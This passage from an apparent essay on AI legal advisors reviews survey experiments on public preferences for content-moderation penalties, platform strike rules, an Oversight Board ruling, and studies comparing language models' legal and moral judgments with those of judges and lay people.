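The parties do not have to follow the forecast when they settle. Within the limits of the law, they may agree for any reason on terms that no court would order. The caterer could apologise and offer to cater the couple's first anniversary party, which might be worth £1,800 to them but cost him only £900. The couple could also accept less than their claim is worth because he has a sick child. Even an advisor that follows the law can legitimately consider lay morality here, because the parties are using their own rights and not imposing a penalty on anybody else. But the view of fairness that matters is these two parties' own, and a survey of the general public is at best a source of suggestions.

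Experiments suggest that many people would welcome terms other than money. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir, who asked Israeli students and businesspeople about remedies that included injunctions, getting a job back and apologies. Only about one in five preferred money to getting what they were owed. The reason for a breach also affects how willing people are to renegotiate. *Unbundling Efficient Breach* reports a laboratory game with real payments in which players were less willing to renegotiate with a partner who wanted to break the contract for profit than with one who wanted to avoid a loss.

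Both findings apply to online dispute resolution, where the parties exchange offers through a website, and to mediation, where a neutral mediator, whether human or AI, helps the parties agree but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose an outcome. If the only question on a form is "How much do you want?", people cannot request an apology or a repair, and they have to answer on an open-ended money scale, where they are least consistent. But the participants in these studies were not in a real dispute. A couple with an unpaid catering bill may prefer £1,500 this week to a better apology, so an advisor should ask them what they want before proposing anything.

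The order of the advice also matters. If William agrees to pay half the fees because he thinks he owes them all, he has not really chosen to be generous. An advisor that first tells him he may owe nothing, and how uncertain that is, lets him accept the same deal for his own reasons, such as avoiding months of letters over a few hundred dollars.

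## Survey experiments on penalties for online posts

Damages have no upper limit, but online platforms choose penalties from a short list, so researchers can offer the public much the same options as a moderator has. Given these options, people agree fairly well on which posts are worse, but they disagree about how heavily to punish them, and their answers vary with their country, their politics and the penalties on offer.

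### Separating the features of a case

Suppose people suspend a politician whose false posts led to a riot, but only warn a student whose false posts led to nothing. They might be reacting to the riot, the politician's job or the size of the audience. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers write many versions of a case and choose every feature at random, so the cases with a riot contain about the same mix of politicians and students as the cases without one. The effect of a feature is then a simple difference, for example:

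effect of repetition = share suspended for a repeat offence − share suspended for a first offence

Each share is an average over all the other features.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, used this design to study false or misleading posts about four subjects. The 1,728 possible cases varied in who held the account, the holder's party, the number of followers, whether the posts were completely false or only misleading, whether the user had posted such content before, and what harm followed. In late 2021, 2,564 Americans judged 16 cases each, deciding whether to remove the posts and then whether to leave the account alone, issue a warning, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely.

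| Subject of the posts | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account, temporarily or indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Opposition to vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

A warning was the most common choice for the account, at 31% to 37% depending on the subject. It was also the median choice for every subject except Holocaust denial, where the median was narrowly a temporary suspension.

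Harm and repeat offences affected respondents' decisions to suspend accounts much more than their decisions to remove posts. Severe harm, such as a violent demonstration in which five people died, raised the chance of suspension by 19 percentage points compared with no harm, but the chance of removal by only 9. A repeat offence raised the chance of suspension by 17 points and the chance of removal by 4. Respondents chose to suspend about 45% of the accounts, so if first and repeat offences were equally common, they suspended roughly 36% of first offenders and 53% of repeat offenders.

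The account holder's identity, party and number of followers made little difference. Whether a post was completely false or merely misleading also mattered little, though a written policy might treat that distinction as important. A developer could turn these effects into a points table much like a sentencing guideline, but the points would measure how many people favour a suspension, not how many days it should last.

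The respondents also knew the consequences of each post, which moderators usually don't. A moderator who reviews a post an hour after it appears cannot know whether anybody will die because of it, and Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that real consequences are much harder to establish. An AI advisor trained on these answers would have to rely on a forecast of harm, and the experiment did not test how people would punish a post that only risked causing harm.

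Republicans split almost evenly on whether to remove posts about three of the subjects, and most chose not to remove posts denying climate change. Most Republicans and independents also chose either a warning or no penalty for the account. Part of the gap between the parties could reflect disagreement about the facts, since 84% of Democrats but 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. But the gap remained among people with accurate beliefs, so better information would probably not close it. Neither party's supporters were harsher on the other side's accounts than on their own side's.

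### Hate speech and the limits of public demand

In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues asked 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans to act as moderators (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). Each person judged eight invented posts, giving 20,976 judgments in total. In each post, one user attacked women, Muslim immigrants or a political camp, and the attacks ranged from mild discrimination to calls for killing. Respondents could choose several penalties for the same post, including dismissal from a job, a fine and prison, which no platform can impose.

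Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of the posts, and Germans on 37%. Americans chose a permanent ban for only 11% of the posts, and Germans for 12%. Germans chose a fine for 21% and Americans for 9%, which fits the law in each country, because German law punishes incitement to hatred and insult while American law protects most such speech. Respondents rarely chose prison (4% of posts in Germany and 2% in America), and only about 4% of the choices would have led to the sender losing a job.

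Severity had by far the largest effect. Respondents were 55 percentage points more likely to favor a platform penalty for an extreme threat of violence than for mild discrimination. But they agreed more on which statements were most hateful than on how platforms should respond. The statement that women "should be punched in the face" ranked among the six most hateful in both countries, yet no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Munzert and colleagues conclude that such inconsistent judgments are a doubtful standard for automated moderation.

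People also rated later posts as less hateful than the first, but were more inclined to delete them. If the raters a developer hires change in the same way, the standard a model learns could depend on how many posts each rater had already seen.

Democrats and Republicans likewise agree more on which posts are worse than on how strictly to treat them. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, ran a conjoint experiment on 3,357 Americans. Respondents chose to remove 60% of the posts that attacked Black people, 59% of those that attacked Jews, and 55% of those that attacked Palestinians or white people. Both parties gave attacks on Black people and Jews priority over attacks on white people, and both were stricter on more severe language. The main exception was that only Democrats treated attacks on Palestinians as worse than attacks on white people. But Democrats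 were generally 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act on almost every type of post. A model trained on the pooled answers would rank posts in an order that most people in both parties accept, but it would be too lenient for Democrats and too strict for Republicans.

In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, more than 40% of decisions closed the account, whereas Americans chose a permanent ban in only 11% of cases in 2019. Solomon and colleagues described a series of posts and asked only whether to deactivate the account, while Munzert's respondents saw a single post and could choose a temporary ban. Lay people used prison less when they could order supervision or community service instead, and the lack of a milder option may similarly have raised the share of closed accounts.

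The broadest evidence comes from a simpler experiment in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed one hateful post to 13,475 people in ten countries, varying only whether it attacked somebody for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. The post, based on an example of a violation in the guidelines of X (formerly Twitter), called for punishing "those filthy animals". About 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, 21% preferred a warning label or a smaller audience, and 7% would have done nothing. The 72% combines removal and suspension, so it is unclear how many people wanted to punish the user as well as take down the post.

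Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. It was lower among people on the political right in eight of the ten countries, with no clear difference in Slovakia and South Africa. In all ten countries, how people weighed free speech against protection from harm predicted their answers. X users wanted less intervention than other people, and Facebook users wanted more. If each company followed its own users' views, the two could punish the same post differently.

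Some of the same researchers had earlier found much weaker demand for moderation. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, offered the same five options to 5,130 Americans in 2022. The posts were rude, intolerant or threatening towards LGBTQ people, billionaires or the driver of a truck with Christian bumper stickers. In the threatening posts, the user threatened to punch the next such person they saw, aiming for the face, which broke the rules of both Facebook and Twitter.

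About 52% of respondents wanted the post removed or the account suspended when the threat was against LGBTQ people, compared with only about 14% when it was against the Christian driver. Only about 11% chose removal for rude and intolerant posts about LGBTQ people. Across all the attacks on billionaires, 21% of respondents wanted any action, even a label. Democrats, who favour moderation more, were overrepresented, so a balanced sample would probably have wanted even less moderation. Pradel and colleagues repeated the LGBTQ experiment two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter and got the same result.

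The two studies conflict less than they seem. The 52% is close to the 56% of Americans who wanted removal or suspension in the ten-country study. That study used a single extreme post about groups that platform rules usually protect. Public demand for penalties is therefore strong for extreme attacks on such groups, especially outside the United States, but weak for ordinary rudeness. A developer who relied only on the 72% figure would build a moderator that most Americans would find too strict on everyday quarrels.

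### How platform rules compare

Facebook and YouTube both record violations as *strikes*, and the penalties get heavier as strikes add up. The table is based on Meta's *Restricting accounts* and Google's YouTube help pages.

| Violations counted | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups | No posting for one week |
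| 3 | Temporary loss of some features | No posting for two more weeks |
| 4 | Temporary loss of some features | Termination of the channel |
| 7 | No posting for one day | |
| 8 | No posting for three days | |
| 9 | No posting for seven days | |
| 10 or more | No posting for 30 days, and eventually loss of the account | |

YouTube's three strikes after the warning must fall within the same 90 days, while Facebook's strikes last a year. Both companies can also close an account after one very serious violation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made its penalties more lenient in 2023. Bickert (2023) explained in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that telling people why a post came down helps prevent repeat offences, and that the company sometimes misjudged posts.

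Many people are harsher than these rules on first offences. Both platforms normally start with a warning, but roughly a third of the choices about first offenders in Kozyreva's experiment were suspensions. A warning was still the most common choice. The public is often milder than the rules on threats. Most respondents would have left up the threat against the Christian driver, with or without a label, although it was a clear violation.

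Since 2025, the companies have mostly relaxed their rules. That January, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. Meta had labeled posts they judged false and shown them to fewer people. It is replacing the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and other users vote on whether to display them. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* lists a possible worldwide expansion among the questions referred to the board. YouTube used to make most terminations final. Its post *The latest news we announced in October* introduced a trial that lets some banned creators apply for a new channel, and they must wait one year to do so, according to its help page. They start without their old videos or subscribers, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Offers Some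 Terminated Accounts a Second Chance*.

X had moved in this direction earlier, when Musk cut its moderation teams after buying the company. However, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that suspensions on the platform are linked to what users post, more consistently for scams and adult content than for hate.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* that these changes go against public opinion. In their surveys, four in five people across ten countries, and 63% of Americans, wanted a ban on speech that incites violence. That is good evidence that the public opposes tolerating incitement, but Meta's changes also concerned milder speech. Leaked documents showed that it planned to allow some insulting generalisations about religious groups. In the experiment by Munzert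 and colleagues, respondents chose no penalty for most posts containing mild vilification. The relaxed rules may therefore be closer to public opinion on such speech than the old ones were.

### The Oversight Board's test for a permanent ban

The Oversight Board, created by Meta, reviews the company's moderation decisions against its own rules and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The treaty binds states, but the Board applies it to Meta through the UN's principles on business and human rights. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality includes using the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim.

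The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first ruling on a permanent ban. The user had more than 70,000 Instagram followers and had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board found that Meta's rule against such threats was clear and that the ban protected the journalist's life and security. It also found that a milder penalty would not have worked, because the threats were credible and the user had ignored many earlier penalties.

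The Oversight Board and the public both weigh harm and repetition, but they treat the size of an account's audience differently. The Board thought a large following made the threats more dangerous. In Kozyreva's experiment, the number of followers had little effect overall, although Democrats and independents were 5 or 6 points more likely to suspend accounts with over a million. Respondents who put free speech first were less willing to remove posts from large accounts. An advisor that followed average opinion would largely ignore audience size, which the Board considers important.

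The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta's penalty system. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, because Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking the rules. The Board suggested adding one that would let users read but not post. Many of Kozyreva's respondents chose a temporary suspension, so an AI advisor that followed the public would recommend a penalty that the platform does not offer but that the human-rights test would support.

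The published rules also contradict each other. Meta's *Disabling accounts* mentions 30-day restrictions after five strikes, while its other page starts them at ten, so no model could follow both. For the most serious cases, the Board found that reviewers had only broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which might lead two reviewers to different results. It asked for more detailed criteria that still leave room for context, as sentencing guidelines try to do. The Board's approval cannot settle whether a company's rules deserve the deference that people give to law.

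More than 750 people submitted comments on the case, and many complained that Meta had banned them by mistake. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts, and others said no human seemed to have read their appeals. The survey experiments don't account for mistaken bans, because respondents knew exactly what the user had posted. People who would suspend a user they knew was guilty might prefer a warning if there were a one-in-ten chance that the account holder was innocent. This question is becoming more pressing because Meta is deploying advanced AI systems across its apps to enforce its content rules.

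### Who should decide

People may accept a penalty they dislike if they trust whoever imposed it. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in 2023 to rate bodies that might decide whether a post was harmfully misleading. Respondents had to imagine that they disagreed with the decision, because that is when legitimacy matters most. Each rated 20 bodies on five seven-point questions, including ones about trust, fairness and the right to decide.

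| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, after discussion | 4.3 |
| Three experts in the subject, without discussion | 4.2 |
| 30 lay people representative of the nation, who passed a knowledge test and discussed the post | 4.2 |
| 30 politically balanced lay people, who passed the test and discussed the post | 4.2 |
| Three politically balanced lay people, with no test or discussion | 3.6 |
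| Three lay people representative of the nation, with no test or discussion | 3.4 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Respondents rated small expert panels highest, but they rated the best lay juries about as highly. When choosing between two bodies, they picked the best lay juries 67% or 68% of the time and the experts with discussion 66%. They found a jury of 3,000 no more acceptable than a jury of 30, which is far cheaper. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the experts, while Democrats preferred the experts. Still, Republicans trusted experts more than small, untested lay juries, and Martel and colleagues doubt that even Meta's right-leaning users wanted the fact-checking partnership to end.

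The lay juries that respondents rated well come close to informed public judgment, because their members receive background information about the post and discuss it before deciding. However, respondents saw no actual decisions, and they rated bodies that would label a post rather than ban its author. A ban is a harsher penalty, so people might demand more expertise or a right of appeal.

The algorithm's low rating is also weaker evidence against AI advisors than it looks. Respondents rated an unnamed "computer algorithm" that made the decision alone, in 2023, when AI was much less capable. They did not rate a jury of 30 that had first read an AI model's recommendation. Martel and colleagues suggest that expert panels or well-qualified lay juries could set the standard for training and testing an algorithm, which might give it some of their legitimacy.

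## Experiments on whose judgments language models reproduce

A language model's answers follow some standard even before a panel or company chooses one for it. Researchers have tried to identify that standard by giving models cases that judges, law students or members of the public had already decided. On questions of law, recent models mostly followed the written rule more closely than judges did. On questions of blame, consent and fairness, models often ranked the importance of the facts as lay people did, but their numerical answers could differ greatly from those of any group.

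### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment on whether judges follow the law or their sympathies. They gave 31 American federal judges the file of an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that was attacking civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution also had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

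Spamann and Klöhn varied two facts independently in a two-by-two design. Half of the judges received a precedent that said such proof was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction. The others received one that required it, which favored reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later character has little to do with his guilt, so a formalist judge should respond to the precedent and ignore the remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same file to 91 students.

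Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave it to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, for a total of 100 runs. The model received the facts and the lawyers' briefs in full, but only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which were too long for it. The percentages in the table follow from the between-group differences that Posner and Saran report.

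| Precedent points to | Defendant | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students who upheld it | GPT-4o runs that upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic one's. They upheld more convictions when precedent did not support them than when it did, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when precedent supported them and 76% when it did not, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. Posner and Saran conclude that the model behaved like the students, who were also formalists.

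The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent suggested reversing, more than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail and the training text reflects this. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a formalist could lawfully have departed from them. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, about eight in each, so their low figure of 40% depends on a handful of decisions.

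A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to decisions by a hundred judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions came out differently, so a judge who consulted such an advisor twice could easily have received opposite advice.

The written reasons suggest why the model and the judges differed. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. No judge mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced many of them. Models learn from published opinions, which contain the reasons judges are willing to give, and from textbooks that portray judges as simply applying the law. A model trained on this material would learn how judges justify their decisions but could easily miss what else influences those decisions. Posner and Saran also consider the explanation that developers have trained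 the model to respect the rule of law.

They then ran fourteen more tests, using seven models at various randomness settings. Twelve of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and the two exceptions both involved GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but it resembled the students less than the older GPT-4o had. Its rates of upholding convictions differed from the students' by about 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by 60, compared with 11 and 21 for GPT-4o.

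A few of these tests showed an effect of sympathy, and in one, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect was reversed. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the sympathetic details from GPT-4o's material. That seems doubtful, because Spamann and Klöhn put those details only in the facts and the briefs.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Most judges don't deal with war crimes, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used an everyday dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

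The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. They made eight versions by varying the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people deserved sympathy (one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer).

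The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5, run 25 times on each version, chose it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

The judges' choices were nearly random but leaned against the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%, apparently because some of them did not want a disfigured woman to be compensated for only a third of her losses. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which leaves more room for judgment.

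Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors. The South Dakota authorities in the file let a court consider other connections, such as where the accident happened and where the parties' relationship was based. One judge chose Kansas because all the woman's treatment and the car rental took place there. If that reading was permissible, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the people who designed the experiment. This explanation does not apply to Wyoming, where the rule is plain. When following that rule meant capping a sympathetic plaintiff's damages, only about a third of the judges did so.

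Older models did worse, as the table shows.

| Decision-maker | Correct state chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored about the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It always chose the state where the two people lived, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Overall accuracy can hide such a consistent error. GPT-4o and the two Llama models avoided the cap as the judges did, possibly because their training text contains the view that such caps are unfair. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of this tendency.

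In both cases the sympathetic facts were legally irrelevant, so ignoring them was correct. In sentencing, some of the same facts are relevant. English law requires the judge to consider whether the man with the hammer is remorseful, so a model that ignored his remorse as merely sympathetic would misapply the law. Neither experiment tested whether models consider such facts when the law requires it.

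### Sentences and the judges' average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically were. The study treats that average as a minimum benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence, and suggests that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

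The finding on consistency is useful, because two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences depending on who tries them. The claim about accuracy is much weaker. In an invented example, five judges give the hammer robber 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average is 4, and the judges are on average 1.2 years away from it. A model that says 5 every time is only one year away, so it beats the judges on this test. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the judges are wrong by 1.4 years on average and the model by 2.

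A model is guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical judge, whatever the right answer is, only if it gives almost exactly the judges' average. Even then, it shares any error the judges have in common. If they all give two years too many, so does the model, and the test cannot detect the error. The judges' average also reflects existing practice, which can differ from what the guideline prescribes.

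Researchers can check some judicial decisions against what happens afterward. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did. The study estimated that following the model could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Researchers cannot check a prison sentence in the same way, because no later event shows whether the robber deserved four years.

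A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), was a pilot that used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. This is the best evidence that a general-purpose model can forecast sentences, but the models may have read the outcomes of the cases during training. Posner and Saran give this risk as a reason for using experiments instead of real cases.

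### Lay judgments of care, consent and small print

The models' answers looked much less like lawyers' answers when Arbel repeated experiments that psychologists and legal scholars had run on ordinary people. A model can recite the law of negligence from memory, so asking it for the legal test would reveal little. Arbel instead changed one fact at a time, as the original experiments had, and gave the model each version in a new session so that it could not see the others. In many sessions, Arbel also gave the model a persona, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat.

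Christopher Jaeger ran an experiment about accidents that a precaution would have prevented. Legal textbooks say that the precaution's cost should matter most, but Jaeger's participants cared more about whether other people took it. On a 21-point scale, they rated failing to take the precaution 5.0 points worse when 90% of people took it than when 10% did. They rated the failure only 1.1 points worse when the precaution was cheap than when it was expensive, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Arbel gave seven models personas, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro were also affected more by how common the precaution was than by its cost. But the pooled effects for the seven models were 9.7 points for how common it was and 4.4 points for its cost, about two and four times the effects in Jaeger's participants.

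Another experiment, by Roseanna Sommers, was about a customer who buys something mainly to collect reward points. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that case. Legal doctrine would suggest the reverse. The models reproduced this odd pattern too, and on the question of consent, seven of the eight did so individually.

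The models' ratings were still very different from people's. When the lie was about the points, people rated the customer's consent 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, while the models rated it 2.4. A researcher could have used the models to learn which lie the public thinks undermines consent more, but would have been misled about whether the public thinks the customer consented at all.

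Arbel's third test used the hidden payment fee from Furth-Matzkin and Sommers. Lay participants in that study mostly thought the fee unfair but expected a court to enforce it. Five of the eight models gave ratings nearer to those of lay people than to those of legally trained people. The ratings from the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium, were nearer to the legally trained group's. Five out of eight is weak evidence that models tend to match lay people, since eight coin tosses give at least five heads more than a third of the time.

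The models' similarity to lay people also varied across the three ratings. The models closely matched lay people on whether a court would enforce the fee, fell about halfway between the two groups on consent, and were more critical of the fee than lay people on fairness. The labels "lay" and "legal" are therefore too broad for a whole model, because its answers to two questions about the same contract can resemble those of different people.

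### Punishing more often than people do

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested punishment directly, with a game that economists use to study fairness. One player divides 30 points between himself and somebody else. An observer with 10 points of her own can then wipe out the first player's share by giving up a set number of her points, which varies from zero to nine. The main experiment compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 participants simulated with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

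All four models punished more often than people did. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds, so where a person would punish half the time, the model would punish about 92% of the time. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. The price of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price went up.

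In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, participants rated their emotions after seeing the division. When the researchers left that question out, people punished less, and so did the models, three of them by a larger margin than people. Developers who ask a legal advisor to comment on how shocking an offence is before recommending a penalty might therefore raise the penalty without meaning to.

The game results do not show that models will recommend long prison terms. Points are worth nothing to a model, so it is not surprising that the number it must give up to punish does not affect its choice. The punishment is also all or nothing. Players cannot choose a small penalty for a small wrong, so the game measures only how readily they punish. The Haifa pilot, which did measure amounts, found sentences about as severe as the courts'.

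A separate and much smaller study looked at sympathy for victims. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to rate the character of Lucia, a student whose classmate borrows her iPad and either returns it or breaks it. Being a victim does not make Lucia a better person, but people in an earlier experiment rated victims half a point higher than non-victims on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3.1 raised her rating by the same amount, and the other four models raised it by more, up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

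This does not contradict the finding that models ignored sympathy in court cases, because Liu measured opinions of a person's character, and no verdict or sentence depended on them. When she did ask for a penalty, the results were mixed. In earlier research on people, defendants in high-prestige jobs got sentences about eight months longer than those in low-prestige jobs. In Liu's case, which involved embezzling from patients, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist. For the two ChatGPT versions and Gemini, the gap between the two defendants was roughly three months or less in either direction, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer.

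Monetary awards varied the most. In a discrimination case whose versions differed only in the employer's prestige, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million. Each version had only ten usable answers, so the averages are rough, but the range shows that a model's awards can be as erratic as a jury's when it has no reference point for the amount.

### Whether instructions can change the standard

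If a model defaults to the wrong standard, users can try telling it which one to use. Engel and colleagues tested this with 41 moral dilemmas, many of them versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian would divert the trolley because that saves more lives. A *deontological* view holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and that nobody may trade one life for others.

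Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, ruling that the state may not weigh lives against each other. A German court would therefore need deontological advice from a model, regardless of how the model tends to reason.

Without instructions, the GPT models were considerably more utilitarian than people. Engel and colleagues then told them to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds, or by balancing the two. GPT-3.5's answers changed with the instructions, but it often declined to decide. GPT-4 stayed utilitarian, and the deontological instruction had almost no effect on it. The newest of the three, o3-mini, followed that instruction but did not balance the two views when told to.

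Declining to decide is less of a fault in an advisor than in a judge, since the judge at least learns that the case is hard. GPT-4's behaviour is more worrying, because a court that had put the correct principle in the prompt might assume that the advice followed it.

Posner and Saran got a similar result when they tried to make GPT-4o decide the war-crimes appeal as the real judges had. They told the model that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, but it mentioned the defendant's good works and dismissed them. The instruction's only effect was to stop precedent from influencing the model's decisions, which nobody wanted. When they asked it to forecast the votes of 25 judges, it predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant's character changed the forecast by more than one vote.

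Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o read a famous legal fable in which five fictional judges with different philosophies consider a killing among trapped cave explorers. The model predicted that two of the five would uphold the general's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But it could describe a philosophy accurately without applying it. When they told it to decide the appeal itself, using each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. Asked to be a *legal realist*, who thinks judges do and should consider the consequences, it used the consequences to defend the rule it was already applying.

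Sympathy mattered under only one prompt, which told GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran regard this as a step towards the human judges, but the effect they report went in the opposite direction, with the model agreeing more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic. A final prompt asking the model to imagine itself as a participant in an experiment changed nothing important.

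All these models are old, and later ones may follow instructions better. In one newer test of the accident case, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and to consider sympathy directly, but it still chose the legally correct state in every run. Whether that is a strength depends on who gives the instruction. A court would not want a lawyer's plea for sympathy to override the law, but a legislature that had just told judges to consider hardship would want the model to obey. A developer can check whether a model follows such instructions by giving it the same case under two instructions that ought to produce different sentences and comparing the results.

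### Whether a model can stand in for the public

If models have absorbed lay judgments, they might replace some of the surveys that an advisor aligned with public opinion would need. Arbel argues for using models this way. American courts often have to decide what an ordinary person would think, for instance whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. Judges mostly rely on their own intuition. Surveys are slow, and by one official estimate cost the federal government $65,000 each. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, the survey it had was about 25 years old.

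Arbel would leave the decision to the judge, who would consult the model as people consult a dictionary and would have to explain any departure from the ordinary view. The proposal fits some legal tests better than others. Whether a label misleads people depends on what they believe, but a constitutional limit on police searches may exist to protect people from what the majority believes.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, provides evidence on how well this would work. They asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things that the law regulates, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of their 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount instead. Patel and colleagues judge that the models tracked people fairly well overall. But typical answers from models and people differed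 a good deal on some questions, as these medians show.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

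On each of these, the models favoured the government or companies more than people did, perhaps partly because they were recalling law. American immigration law sets a period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, which is what nearly all the models answered. If so, a model asked for the public's view may give the legal rule instead, and a researcher who used its answers to compare public opinion with the law would underestimate how much they differ.

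The models also disagreed with one another much less than people did. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. This is a serious defect in a substitute for a poll, because a developer needs the real spread to see how far the mean and the median differ. The models' pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of white, male, older and more educated participants than to that of others. Averaging over more models would not remove these differences, because they ran in the same direction in every family of models.

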